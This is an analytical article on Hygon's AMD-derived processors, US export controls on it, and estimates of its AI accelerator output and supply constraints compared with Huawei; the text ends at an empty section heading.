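# Hygon and the debate over US chip export controls on China

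## Hygon, its AMD licence and the US restrictions

Hygon Information Technology is a Beijing-based semiconductor company that designs processors for servers and data centres. It owns no factories and relies on a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. Hygon has two product lines. Its central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run a computer, use x86, the instruction set of Intel and AMD processors. Its AI accelerators, which it calls "deep computing units" (DCUs), do the parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The company was founded in October 2014 as Tianjin Haiguang Advanced Technology Investment (THATIC). Its initial public offering in Shanghai in August 2022 raised 10.6 billion yuan. Its largest shareholder, with about 28%, is Sugon, a Chinese maker of supercomputers. The two companies announced a merger in May 2025 and called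 it off that December.

Hygon is cited in debates over whether US export controls limit China's AI computing power. It started with an American processor design that it obtained legally, came under US trade restrictions in 2019, and has continued to sell chips since. Whether those sales are evidence against the controls depends on what the US prohibited and when, and the rules changed substantially between 2019 and 2024.

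### The AMD joint ventures

AMD was losing money when it made the deal. AMD (2016) reported revenue of $832 million and a net loss of $109 million for the first quarter of 2016. It also announced that it had licensed high-performance processor technology to a new joint venture with THATIC for $293 million, more than a third of that quarter's revenue. AMD would receive the money in stages as the venture reached agreed milestones, and had received $52 million by the end of the quarter. It also expected royalties on future chip sales. The venture would develop chips for servers in China, which AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, called the fastest-growing region of the server market.

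The "joint venture" was really two companies, both in Chengdu, with different owners in control.

- Chengdu Haiguang Microelectronics (HMC) belonged 51% to AMD and 49% to Hygon. It held the licensed technology and ordered the silicon from GlobalFoundries, a US foundry.
- Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit Design belonged 70% to Hygon and 30% to AMD. It worked with HMC on the rest of the design and the packaging, then sold the finished processors in China.

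Because of legal limits on licensing x86 technology to China, the technology stayed in a company that AMD controlled, while a company controlled by Hygon dealt with the customers. GlobalFoundries was an unsurprising choice of foundry. AMD had set it up in 2009 and, though it no longer owned any of it, was still bound by contract to buy nearly all its microprocessors there, according to AMD's *10-K* (2017), its annual report for 2016.

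AMD's filings describe joint ventures between AMD and THATIC, as Hygon was then called, which makes THATIC the Chinese partner. Some published accounts wrongly describe THATIC itself as the joint venture and AMD as its main owner.

The first product, a server processor called Dhyana, reached the Chinese market in 2018. It was close to a copy of AMD's Epyc server chip, built on AMD's first-generation Zen design, and Hygon's own contribution was modest. Supporting it in the core of the Linux operating system took fewer than 200 lines of new code. The clearest change was in cryptography, where the Chinese algorithms SM2, SM3 and SM4 replaced the usual international ones. Dhyana matched its AMD equivalent on integer arithmetic but was slower on floating-point arithmetic, which scientific computing depends on.

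The licence covered only the original Zen design and would not extend to Zen 2, as Su confirmed at a trade show in Taipei in 2019, shortly before the US government acted against Hygon. AMD's 2016 announcement concerns server processors and does not mention a separate accelerator. The deal therefore explains the origin of Hygon's CPUs much better than that of its DCUs.

### The 2019 listing

The US Commerce Department's Entity List names organisations to which exports of US technology need a licence. On 24 June 2019 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security added Sugon, Hygon and both Chengdu companies, along with a military-owned computing institute in Wuxi. The terms were about as strict as the list then allowed. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) required a licence for every item subject to US export regulations. Officials would presume that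 they should refuse applications, and none of the usual exceptions applied.

The entries use two spellings. "Higon" is the parent company, with THATIC among its aliases, while "Hygon" appears as an alias of the Chengdu design company. Both companies are on the list, so the difference in spelling has no practical effect. The agency described the design company as majority-owned by Hygon and said Hygon owned a substantial share of HMC, which fits the 70% and 49% stakes.

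The agency's reasons for acting mostly concerned Sugon, one of three organisations leading China's work on exascale computers, which can perform a billion billion operations a second. Sugon had publicly acknowledged having military customers. The agency did not allege that Hygon had made military sales. It reasoned that because Sugon was Hygon's "majority owner" and Hygon part-owned the two Chengdu companies, all three posed a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US interests.

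The ownership claim is hard to reconcile with Sugon's current stake of about 28%, which makes it Hygon's largest shareholder but not its majority owner. The discrepancy has no legal effect, because the listing names Hygon in its own right. The US government restricted Hygon in 2019 as part of a supercomputing group with military customers. The decision does not mention AI accelerators, so it makes little sense to judge the listing as if it had been meant to stop them.

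In practice, the listing stopped AMD from licensing further technology to the joint ventures and HMC from ordering silicon from GlobalFoundries. Losing the foundry was much more serious, because it left Hygon with a working processor design but without the manufacturer that produced it. AMD had already said that no newer design would follow, so the ban on new licences mainly made permanent a limit that AMD had set itself.

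The listing could not recover the design. A licence requirement applies to future exports, re-exports and transfers, and the 2019 rule even let through shipments that were already on their way to a port. Hygon kept access to the original Zen technology and could go on developing it alone. The requirement formally also covers transfers inside China of items subject to US regulations, but US officials have no shipment to stop when a design is already on servers in Chengdu. Controls on knowledge generally have this weakness, and the US government had accepted the risk earlier, when the Defense and Commerce departments let the Zen transfer go ahead.

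### The stricter rule of October 2022

The 2019 listing also left a large gap because it covered only items "subject to" US regulations. A chip made in Taiwan or South Korea for a Chinese customer was often not subject to them, even if the factory used many American machines. Hygon could not use GlobalFoundries, but the listing alone did not generally prevent an Asian foundry from taking its orders.

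The US Bureau of Industry and Security closed most of that gap more than three years later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It used the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. The agency wrote a new version of the rule for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including Hygon, both Chengdu companies and Sugon, and marked their entries with a "footnote 4". The new version took effect for them on 21 October 2022, ten weeks after Hygon's share sale.

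A foreign-made item needs a US licence under footnote 4 if it passes two tests, one about how it was made and one about who it is for:

- The item is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or comes from a plant that is itself such a product, or whose major components are.
- The seller knows that a footnote 4 company is a party to the transaction, or that the item will go into, or help to make, something that such a company produces, buys or orders.

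The rule does not list the foundries it affects, but it is fairly safe to infer that it covers chips TSMC or Samsung make for Hygon. Both companies use American equipment, which meets the first test, and having Hygon as the customer meets the second. Such orders have needed a US licence since October 2022, and applications under Hygon's entry still face a presumption of denial. These restrictions apply to both CPUs and DCUs, however old the manufacturing technology.

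The rule is vulnerable because of the word "knows". A foundry that takes an order from an unfamiliar company it has no reason to connect to Hygon has not knowingly supplied Hygon.

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company at the centre of most research on this subject, had come under a similar rule earlier, through "footnote 1". The law firm Pillsbury noted the resemblance in EMSNow's *Pillsbury Law Group Analysis of Recent U.S. Commerce China-Related Export Controls*, and the two texts are nearly the same, except that footnote 4 adds some encryption software and technology. The difference in date matters more, because Hygon was on the Entity List from 2019 to 2022 without a foreign direct product rule of this kind. What happened to Huawei's supply of foreign chips in those years is therefore no guide to what happened to Hygon's.

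The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it needed the change because many supercomputer parts based on US technology are made outside the United States, and conventional controls would not effectively limit the American contribution to what these organisations were building. In 2022 it also described all five of the 2019 additions as involved in exascale computing with military ties, which goes further than the finding about Hygon it published in 2019.

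### The other layers of control

Besides controls on named companies, the system has three other layers, which apply to China as a whole and affect Hygon in different ways.

The best-known US restriction covers finished chips. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send China any chip above certain performance thresholds, or a computer containing one, whoever the buyer is. A companion foreign direct product rule applies the same requirement to advanced chips made abroad. A company headquartered in China also needs a US licence to send the production technology for an advanced chip out of China if it used US software to develop that technology. A Chinese designer of a powerful accelerator therefore faces one US restriction when it sends the files to a foreign foundry and another when the foundry ships the chips back, even if the designer is not on any US restricted-party list.

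The next layer of controls covers chipmaking equipment. The 2022 rule controlled specific machines for depositing thin layers of metal. It also required a licence for any item subject to US regulations if the exporter knows it will help a factory in China make advanced chips. For processors, that means chips made at a process node of 16 or 14 nanometres or below. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers denote more advanced generations. Americans need a licence even to service equipment at such factories. Factories in China owned by companies from the United States or certain allied countries are treated case by case, so the rule mainly restricts Chinese-owned ones. Hygon buys no such machines, so these controls affect it through whichever Chinese foundry makes its chips.

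In December 2024 the US government added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to its export controls on China. HBM is stacked memory placed beside an accelerator's processor to feed it data quickly. Server CPUs ordinarily don't use it, so for Hygon the control affects DCUs. The restriction may also be less new to Hygon than to other Chinese chip designers. As footnote 4 is worded, a foreign memory maker whose plants depend on US equipment already needed a licence to supply Hygon from October 2022. The newer control covers sales to China generally, which makes it harder to buy HBM through a company that is not on the Entity List.

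These layers treat CPUs and accelerators differently, and Hygon sells both. AMD's annual report describes a CPU as processing data serially and directing the other parts of the machine, while a graphics processor performs the same operation on many pieces of data at once. AI accelerators developed from graphics processors, and AMD was already listing neural networks among the uses of graphics processors in early 2017. Because they work in parallel, these chips perform far more operations per second than CPUs, and the chip thresholds measure performance.

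The 2022 rule applies to any chip that meets its performance parameters, however it is labelled, including chips that the control list classifies under another heading. It would therefore cover a CPU with enough parallel arithmetic built in, but not a weak enough accelerator. An ordinary CPU can also need a licence, because the rule restricts many less advanced chips if the seller knows they are for a supercomputer in China. The rule defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops (100 million billion operations a second) in double-precision arithmetic, or 200 in single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. Sugon was working towards roughly this kind of machine.

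If a Chinese chip designer is not on the US Entity List, whether a foreign foundry may take its order can depend on whether the chip is a CPU or an accelerator. This makes no difference for Hygon, because footnote 4 applies to both. The distinction still matters when Hygon is used as evidence in the export control debate, because its revenue combines the two product lines, and a server CPU sold to a government office adds almost nothing to China's capacity to train AI models.

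The Bureau of Industry and Security gave two purposes for the 2022 package, each with a different standard of success. One was to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips and to develop AI and supercomputing for uses such as weapons design, military decision-making and surveillance. The other was to limit China's ability to make such chips itself. The agency considered the capacity to "produce indigenously within China" the most advanced types contrary to US national security. Preventing a domestic alternative was therefore an official aim from the start of the 2022 controls, and it is the aim most relevant to Hygon. A DCU made in a Chinese factory with Chinese memory would be evidence that this aim had failed, unlike one made abroad before October 2022. The strength of that evidence would depend on how good the chip was and how many Hygon could get.

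## How many AI chips Hygon makes, and how analysts count them

Hygon looks large or small depending on the measure. Four measures appear in the debate over export controls, and writers often treat them as interchangeable:

- Revenue is the money Hygon takes from selling all its processors, CPUs included.
- Cards shipped is the number of AI accelerators that leave for customers, whatever their quality.
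- Peak computing power is the number of chips multiplied by the most operations each could perform per second on paper.
- Useful performance is how fast the chips finish a real job, such as training a model. It also depends on memory, on the links between chips and on software.

Useful performance matters most for judging the controls, but it is also the hardest to find out. Nearly all the published numbers are for the other three.

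### ChinaTalk's estimate

In spring 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk tried to count every AI chip that China can use, including chips that Chinese companies designed, bought legally, smuggled in or rented in data centres abroad. Its *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put Hygon's sales to date at about 160,000 chips, or 26,560 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. ChinaTalk converted chips to this unit by dividing each chip's peak operations per second on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, a method it took from the research group Epoch AI.

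ChinaTalk appears to have counted every Hygon chip as 0.166 of an H100, since 160,000 times 0.166 is exactly 26,560. At that rate, it takes about six Hygon chips to match one H100 on paper. Hygon has sold several generations of accelerator, so the rate is probably too high for some and too low for others.

ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies had produced about 904,000 H100-equivalents in total, with a 90% confidence range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Hygon accounts for about 3% of the central estimate and Huawei for more than three-quarters. ChinaTalk put all the computing power available to China at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Hygon's share of that total is about 1%. If the Hygon figure is right, these ranges put its share at 2.4% to 4.7% of Chinese production and 0.6% to 1.5% of all the computing power available to China.

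A companion article by Nick Corvino instead estimated how much computing power China would need to train and run its models, and also arrived at roughly 2.8 million. The agreement somewhat supports the total, but it doesn't help check the Hygon figure, because an error of 26,560 would be too small to notice in either estimate.

ChinaTalk considers its figures for Chinese production more reliable than those for smuggled or rented chips, because company reports contain much of the necessary information. But Hygon discloses less than some of its rivals. The sales tables in its *2025年年度报告* (2026), the annual report for 2025, group all its products as "high-end processors" and give the ratio of units sold to units made (98.84%), but neither number. Cambricon, another Beijing designer of AI chips, publishes both. The 160,000 figure is therefore best read as an indication of scale.

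### IDC's count for 2025

The market research firm IDC counts cards shipped in a single year. Reuters reviewed IDC's figures and reported them in *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026), published by Khaleej Times. About 4 million AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025. Nvidia supplied around 2.2 million, Chinese companies 1.65 million and AMD 160,000. Hygon shipped 5% of the Chinese companies' cards, or roughly 82,500, which is 2% of the whole market. Because the 5% is rounded, the true number could be between about 74,000 and 91,000.

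| Designer | Chips sold to date, ChinaTalk | H100-equivalents, ChinaTalk | H100-equivalents per chip | Cards shipped in 2025, IDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1,250,000 | 701,000 | 0.56 | 812,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 | 0.15 | 265,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 | 0.13 | 116,000 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 0.26 | 116,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | 0.17 | about 82,500 |

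The two chip counts for Hygon do not conflict, because ChinaTalk's is cumulative from Hygon's first accelerator sales, while IDC's covers only 2025. The difference between them, 77,500 cards, equals Hygon's sales outside 2025 only if ChinaTalk and IDC counted the same products in the same way. ChinaTalk did not subtract chips that have worn out, so its figure is not the number now in use.

These counts can vary widely with the definition used. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) forecast that Chinese companies would ship 2.123 million "high-end" cloud accelerators in 2026, up 136% from the year before. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, just over half of IDC's 1.65 million. Most of the gap is presumably cards that DIGITIMES does not count as high-end, possibly including some of Hygon's.

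Cambricon's sales provide a rough check on IDC's figures. The company reported selling 117,436 units of all kinds in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that about 110,000 of them were its main AI accelerator. IDC's figure for Cambricon, 116,000, is close to both. This makes its Hygon figure more credible, although IDC may have had less data on Hygon, which publishes little.

Hygon's share also depends on whether analysts count chips or computing power. The company accounts for 6.5% of the Chinese chips in ChinaTalk's count but only 3% of the H100-equivalents, because Huawei's chips are much faster on paper. One Ascend 910C, the more powerful of the two Huawei models in the count, equals between four and five Hygon chips when measured in H100-equivalents.

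### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

The H100-equivalent lets analysts add different chips together, but it can rank them misleadingly. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with the 2023 export rules, counts as 0.15 of an H100, slightly less than Hygon's 0.166. Yet ChinaTalk says the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at inference, the work of running a model after training. Inference often depends more on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory than on how fast it can calculate, and Nvidia gave the H20 unusually fast memory.

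The unit also leaves out capabilities that Hygon's customers may want. Hygon sells its DCUs for scientific computing as well as AI, and advertises that they handle every common number format. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit arithmetic, and the circuits for it take up space on a chip without raising its 8-bit score.

A third difficulty is that the estimate relies on the chips' specified peak speed, which they may not reach in practice. ChinaTalk warns that it is considerably less certain whether Chinese AI chips perform as their makers promise. If Hygon's chips fall further short of their specifications than Nvidia's do, the figure of 26,560 overstates how much AI work they can do. Memory limits and weaker software could also make the figure too high. The estimate is therefore better evidence of how much hardware Hygon has sold than of how much AI work that hardware can do.

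### Why revenue misleads

Hygon's revenue rose 57% to 14.4 billion yuan in 2025, more than twice the roughly 6.5 billion yuan that Cambricon earned from its data-centre AI chips. But according to IDC, Hygon shipped about 30% fewer cards than Cambricon, so revenue is a poor measure of how many AI chips it sells.

Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* put Hygon's AI chip revenue at 2.74 billion yuan for the first nine months of 2025, up 45% on a year earlier. Hygon's quarterly figures show total revenue of 9.49 billion yuan for the same period. AI chips therefore brought in about 29% of the total, and CPUs brought in most of the rest.

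Hygon's AI chip sales also grew more slowly than the rest of its business. *海光信息（688041）*, a report by Fang (2025) for the broker Donghai Securities, gives company-wide revenue growth of 54.65% for the same nine months. If both growth rates are right, revenue from everything other than AI chips rose by about 59%, and the AI share fell from 31% to 29%. This weakens the case for treating Hygon's growth in 2025 as a measure of China's progress in AI accelerators.

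The 2.74 billion figure is uncertain because Nikkei Asia did not name its source, and Hygon's sales tables cannot confirm it because they do not separate CPUs from DCUs. But it is consistent with IDC's count. If AI chips made up 29% of revenue for all of 2025, they brought in about 4.2 billion yuan, or roughly 50,000 yuan for each of the 82,500 cards IDC counted. That price is plausible, since Epoch AI estimates that Cambricon's main accelerator sold for an average of 58,760 yuan that year.

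Hygon's research spending shows the same pattern. Of the 4.09 billion yuan the company spent on its listed development projects in 2025, about 70% went to CPUs, 17% to DCUs, and the rest to a project serving both.

Hygon's revenue kept growing in 2026, though the same problem affects every figure. Company-wide revenue rose 68% in the first quarter, to 4.03 billion yuan, according to Hygon's quarterly report, *2026年第一季度报告* (2026). DIGITIMES's *China AI chip demand lifts Hygon revenue 67%, Sugon profit 34%* reports a 66.5% rise for the first half of the year, and Li (2026), in *Hygon's revenue jumps 58% on AI chip demand*, reports a 57.58% rise for the first nine months. Together these figures imply nine-month revenue of about 15 billion yuan, with growth slowing to around 45% in the third quarter.

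These figures don't show how many AI chips Hygon sold in 2026. Nine-month revenue rose 58%, or about 5.5 billion yuan. AI chip revenue would have stayed at 2.74 billion yuan if the whole increase came from CPUs, or tripled to 8.2 billion if it all came from DCUs. The actual figure is almost certainly in between, but the growth in total revenue doesn't narrow the range.

News coverage tends to obscure this uncertainty. Caixin Global's *China's AI Chipmakers Are Turning Self-Reliance Into Sales* (2026) grouped Hygon with Cambricon and Moore Threads as China's three leading developers of graphics processors and compared their earnings. *Chinese Nvidia alternatives project massive sales as AI chip demand surges* (Cao, 2026) explained that Hygon makes both CPUs and AI chips, but the revenue forecast in the article covered the two together. Headlines that credit AI demand may be right even when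 the chips sold are CPUs, since AI servers need those too.

Revenue is also a poor guide to where the chips end up. Hygon sells mainly to server manufacturers. In 2025 one unnamed customer, which Hygon describes as a related party, accounted for 57% of its sales. Hygon said that customer's orders jumped because it was purchasing for a "special project". The accounts show that the chips went to the customer, but not whether anyone is using them yet.

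### The DCU line and the A100 comparison

Hygon's DCUs are general-purpose graphics processors, the type of chip that Nvidia and AMD also sell for AI. All of them belong to its 8000 series. Fang dates the generations as follows:

- Hygon began designing the first in October 2018 and was selling it by the end of 2021.
- Development of the second started in January 2020, and it went on sale in 2023.
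- The third, in development from 2022, reached the market in 2025.
- The fourth was still in development in December 2025.

In its annual report, Hygon emphasises the current series' strong parallel computing, energy efficiency, high-bandwidth memory and support for both training and inference, but gives no speeds. Hygon claims to have adapted its DCUs to 365 mainstream AI models and to cover 99% of the world's "non-closed" models. Its examples include ChatGPT, which is a closed product, so the company may mean the open models that OpenAI has also released. A model that is compatible with a chip may still run slowly on it.

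Compatibility also explains why the DCU is usually compared with Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip that went on sale in 2020. Nikkei Asia calls the DCU a leading Chinese alternative to the A100 because it works with mainstream AI software. Most of that software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and Hygon offers a "CUDA-like" environment to make switching easier. Fang, who was recommending Hygon's shares, says the DCU covers more than 99% of operators, the basic calculations from which AI programs are built. That coverage is a commercial advantage because rewriting software is expensive, but it doesn't measure the chip's speed.

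ChinaTalk's figures put an A100 at 0.315 of an H100, so the average Hygon chip has about 53% of an A100's peak speed. Epoch AI lists the A100 at 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which would put the average Hygon chip at roughly 330 trillion. That number is a back-calculation from ChinaTalk's conversion rate, not a specification published by Hygon. The newest DCU may well be faster than this average. Even so, Hygon's software can be described as an "alternative to the A100" much more safely than its chip can.

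Neither side of the comparison is based on an independent test. ChinaTalk calculated from paper specifications, while Nikkei Asia relied on compatibility. A useful test would run the same models on both chips and record the time taken, the energy used and how performance changed as more chips were added.

### What changes when a dataset omits Hygon

Many estimates of China's computing power draw on Epoch AI's dataset of AI chip sales, which ChinaTalk used for Huawei and Nvidia. The dataset tracks only two Chinese designers, Huawei and Cambricon. Epoch AI says the chip families it leaves out probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, but it does not discuss Hygon in particular.

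Epoch AI's method for Cambricon would be difficult to apply to Hygon. Cambricon discloses how many units it sells, and data-centre AI chips bring in more than 99% of its revenue, so Epoch AI could remove a small number of cheaper chips and divide the remaining revenue by the remaining units. Doing the same for Hygon would require a unit count and a reliable split between CPUs and DCUs.

Leaving out Hygon alone makes little difference to a national total. ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese production would fall from 904,000 to about 877,000 H100-equivalents, and its estimate of all computing power available to China would fall by 1%. The confidence range for Chinese production is 540,000 H100-equivalents wide, about twenty times Hygon's contribution. Even if every Hygon chip matched an A100, Hygon would account for only about 5% of Chinese production.

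Leaving out all the smaller designers matters more. In ChinaTalk's count, companies other than Huawei and Cambricon produced about 159,000 H100-equivalents, or 18% of the Chinese total, and Hygon accounts for a sixth of that 159,000. Companies other than Huawei and Cambricon have a larger share when measured in cards, at 44% of the Chinese cards that IDC counted in 2025.

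## Factories, memory and stockpiles: what limits Hygon's output

Hygon can sell only as many DCUs as other companies will build for it, and a shortage at any step of production holds up the rest. Hygon sets the specification, designs and checks the chip, and sends the finished layout to a foundry. The foundry prints that layout many times onto a silicon wafer, and each good copy becomes a die, the piece of silicon inside a chip. A packaging company then mounts the dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory and tests the result.

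### Who makes the chips

Hygon has not disclosed who has made its chips since it lost GlobalFoundries in 2019. Its annual report for 2025 identifies its five largest suppliers only by rank. In the report, Hygon also warns that some suppliers would be hard to replace, and that its place on the Entity List could lead them to stop dealing with it.

Two press reports guess at which foundry Hygon would use, but neither gives evidence of an actual order. heise's *Hygon C86-5G* calls the 7-nanometre process at SMIC, China's largest foundry, an obvious choice for Hygon's next server CPU, because US restrictions bar TSMC from supplying the company. Notebookcheck's older article, *AMD EPYC CPU clone Hygon C86 developed in China*, predicted that Hygon would turn to TSMC or to new Chinese foundries.

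The dates of the DCUs are better evidence of where they were made. The first generation went on sale before the October 2022 rule, so a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea could probably have made it legally. The second went on sale in 2023, and its wafers could date from before or after the rule. Hygon only began developing the third in 2022, so its wafers almost certainly date from after the rule. A Chinese foundry made them unless the US government granted a licence, which is unlikely, or somebody evaded the rule.

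SMIC is the most likely manufacturer of the third generation. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, is also moving into advanced chips, according to Nikkei Asia, but it probably started too recently to have made a chip that was on sale in 2025. A Chinese chip executive told the newspaper that "all these Chinese chip developers" had turned to domestic manufacturers. That presumably includes Hygon, though the executive did not name it.

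Hygon's accounts also suggest that its suppliers are Chinese. At the end of 2025 it owed suppliers 1.11 billion yuan, only 22 million of it in dollars, according to the notes to its audited accounts (*二〇二五年度财务报表附注*, 2026). A company buying wafers directly from TSMC or Samsung would normally owe much more in dollars. This is only a hint, because a Chinese distributor can sell foreign parts for yuan.

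The notes also help narrow down which supplier could be a foundry. Hygon paid its fourth-largest supplier 585.5 million yuan, exactly what it paid in intellectual property fees to a minority shareholder in one of its subsidiaries. That shareholder is presumably AMD. The third-largest supplier also appears to be a related party that mainly sold technical services. If Hygon buys directly from a foundry and the foundry is in the top five, it is one of the other three, which Hygon paid between 511 million and 1.46 billion yuan each.

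Hygon is more open about packaging. It says it has assembled a complete domestic supply chain for this work, though it names no companies. Packaging and testing cost it 1.23 billion yuan in 2025, up 45%, and Hygon says tight capacity at its contractors pushed up their fees. It mentions no other capacity shortage in explaining its higher costs. Wafers and memory may also have been scarce, but the omission is a reason not to assume that Hygon has the same bottleneck as Huawei.

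### The competition for advanced wafers

If SMIC makes Hygon's chips, Hygon has to compete for capacity with nearly every other Chinese designer of AI chips. In February 2026 Nikkei Asia reported that China was producing fewer than 20,000 wafers of relatively advanced chips and aimed to reach 100,000 within one to two years. One of its sources also mentioned a target of 500,000 additional wafers by 2030. The article gives no period for these numbers, but the industry usually counts wafers per month.

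The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a much higher estimate. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) forecast that SMIC alone would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, and they called this conservative. Their figure for SMIC is more than twice the lower estimate for all of China.

The most likely explanation is that the two figures measure different things. Patel and colleagues estimated capacity, the number of wafers SMIC's machines could process. Nikkei Asia's sources described output, which can lag well behind capacity while a foundry brings new lines into use. The 45,000 figure was also a forecast from September 2025, and SMIC may have missed it. Some of the gap could also come from differences in how production lines are classified. An executive told Nikkei Asia that SMIC does not explicitly describe any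 of its plants as advanced, so outsiders have to decide which lines count.

The two sources also differ on growth. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's capacity to reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, an increase of about 80% in two years. Nikkei Asia reported a national target of a fivefold increase in the same time or less. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers a doubling of wafer capacity at foundries such as SMIC as a possible strategy, not a forecast.

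Wafer counts are also a poor guide to the number of working chips, because large dies fail much more often than small ones. In an example from Epoch AI, a defect density that leaves 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone dies working would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. Fewer large dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer yields about 30 times as many working phone chips as working large ones. Patel and colleagues say this is why SMIC had given AI chips a fairly small share of its capacity.

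Hygon may face the same choice within its own business. If it makes CPUs and DCUs on the same process, each wafer used for one is unavailable for the other, and CPUs bring in most of its revenue. Building large chips from several smaller dies can reduce the penalty for their size, and Hygon says it uses such designs. But it does not publish its die sizes or yields, so even with a reliable figure for its wafer supply, outsiders could not calculate how many DCUs it makes.

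Central and local officials help decide how much wafer capacity each chip developer gets, two people told Nikkei Asia. Huawei has the most support, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head, Sugon and then smaller designers such as Moore Threads and MetaX.

The ranking names Sugon, not Hygon. The sources may well have meant both, since the two companies are closely linked and Sugon mainly builds computers. But the same article discusses Hygon separately by name, so the ranking is weak evidence that Hygon comes fourth in line. It is better evidence that Hygon's output, like its rivals', depends partly on official decisions.

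### Huawei's stockpiles and the memory bottleneck

The best estimates of supply concern Huawei, and many of them depend on stockpiles. That word covers several different things:

- Finished chips can go straight into servers.
- Dies still need memory and packaging.
- HBM needs dies to serve, and has to suit the design of the chip. Huawei's older memory stacks do not fit its newest HBM-based accelerator.
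- Chipmaking tools belong to foundries and memory makers. They can keep producing for years, so they don't run out in the way that parts do.
- Ordinary company inventory is an accounting total. It can include raw materials, half-finished goods and unsold products, whether or not the company is preparing for sanctions.

Huawei had large reserves of both dies and memory. Patel and colleagues estimate that it obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls, which would be enough for about 1.45 million Ascend 910Cs at two dies each. According to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025), the research firm TechInsights took apart several 910Cs and found TSMC dies and components from Samsung and SK Hynix. These teardowns are evidence of where the parts came from, but not of how many Huawei obtained.

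The memory reserve resulted mostly from advance warning. The US government announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung directly supplied China with 11.4 million stacks, 7 million of them in that final month. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million. A 910C needs eight stacks, so 13 million would supply about 1.6 million chips.

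Chinese factories could not quickly replace this supply. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. Huawei's 910C uses eight stacks, so that is enough for 250,000 chips, the low end of their range of 250,000 to 300,000. They thought SMIC could make enough dies for several million 910Cs, so they believed memory had replaced wafers as the limit on Huawei's production.

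CXMT and SMIC had also bought years' worth of chipmaking tools in advance. Patel and colleagues say Japan and the Netherlands often match new US equipment controls months late or not at all, which gives Chinese buyers time to place rush orders. These tools could eventually help Hygon if its suppliers use them to expand.

Epoch AI projects that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, about five times what CXMT's HBM would support in the SemiAnalysis estimate. Its breakdown by memory source explains most of the difference:

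| Huawei chip | Units in 2026, Epoch AI | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled HBM, partly preserved by smuggling in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 240,000 of these chips use Chinese-made HBM, which is close to the SemiAnalysis figure. Most of the rest either use a Huawei design that needs no HBM or draw on what remained of Huawei's HBM stockpile. The 950DT also needs fewer stacks than the 910C, so the two estimates don't represent quite the same amount of memory. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative and expects the stockpile to run out during 2026. It estimates production for the whole year at 880,000 H100-equivalents.

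### How far the memory problem extends to Hygon

Hygon's DCUs use HBM too, and Ubergizmo (2026) describes the new model as having it. But Hygon's annual report mentions HBM only for the product line as a whole, and does not give the supplier, the type of HBM or the number of stacks per chip. Any of these details could change the conclusion. For example, a DCU designed for older HBM could use stacks that Huawei's 950DT cannot.

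Epoch AI's model gives a rough idea of how little Chinese-made HBM is available to companies other than Huawei. Epoch AI assumes that in 2026 Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, which makes a tenth as much as CXMT. If that is enough for 240,000 Huawei chips, the remaining quarter of CXMT's output would be enough for about 70,000 chips with the same amount of memory each. Epoch AI names Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba as competitors for this supply. It does not mention Hygon, which would presumably be competing for it too.

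Hygon alone shipped roughly 82,500 cards in 2025, by IDC's count. Unless its chips need much less memory than Huawei's, it could not ship that many in 2026 with only a small share of CXMT's surplus. It would need old stock, smuggled memory, a supplier willing to sell it more, or a design that uses something other than HBM.

Hygon is small enough that a reserve that would supply Huawei for a few months could last it for years. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the 13 million stockpiled memory stacks went to Huawei, which leaves 2.6 million for everyone else. At four to eight stacks per DCU, an assumption made only to show the scale, Hygon's 2025 shipments would have used 330,000 to 660,000. But there is no public evidence that Hygon has such a reserve, and the SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI estimates of dies and memory stacks don't include a figure for it.

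The wider memory market makes the shortage harder to relieve. Wang (2026) reports in *A股半年报全景扫描 AI如何成为业绩增长核心引擎* that CXMT's revenue rose 874% to 150.3 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. The company expected the global shortage of DRAM, the type of memory used to build HBM, to last through the second half. CXMT now has plenty of money to expand HBM production, but it earns so much from ordinary memory that it has less commercial reason to convert its lines to HBM.

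### What Hygon's inventory can prove

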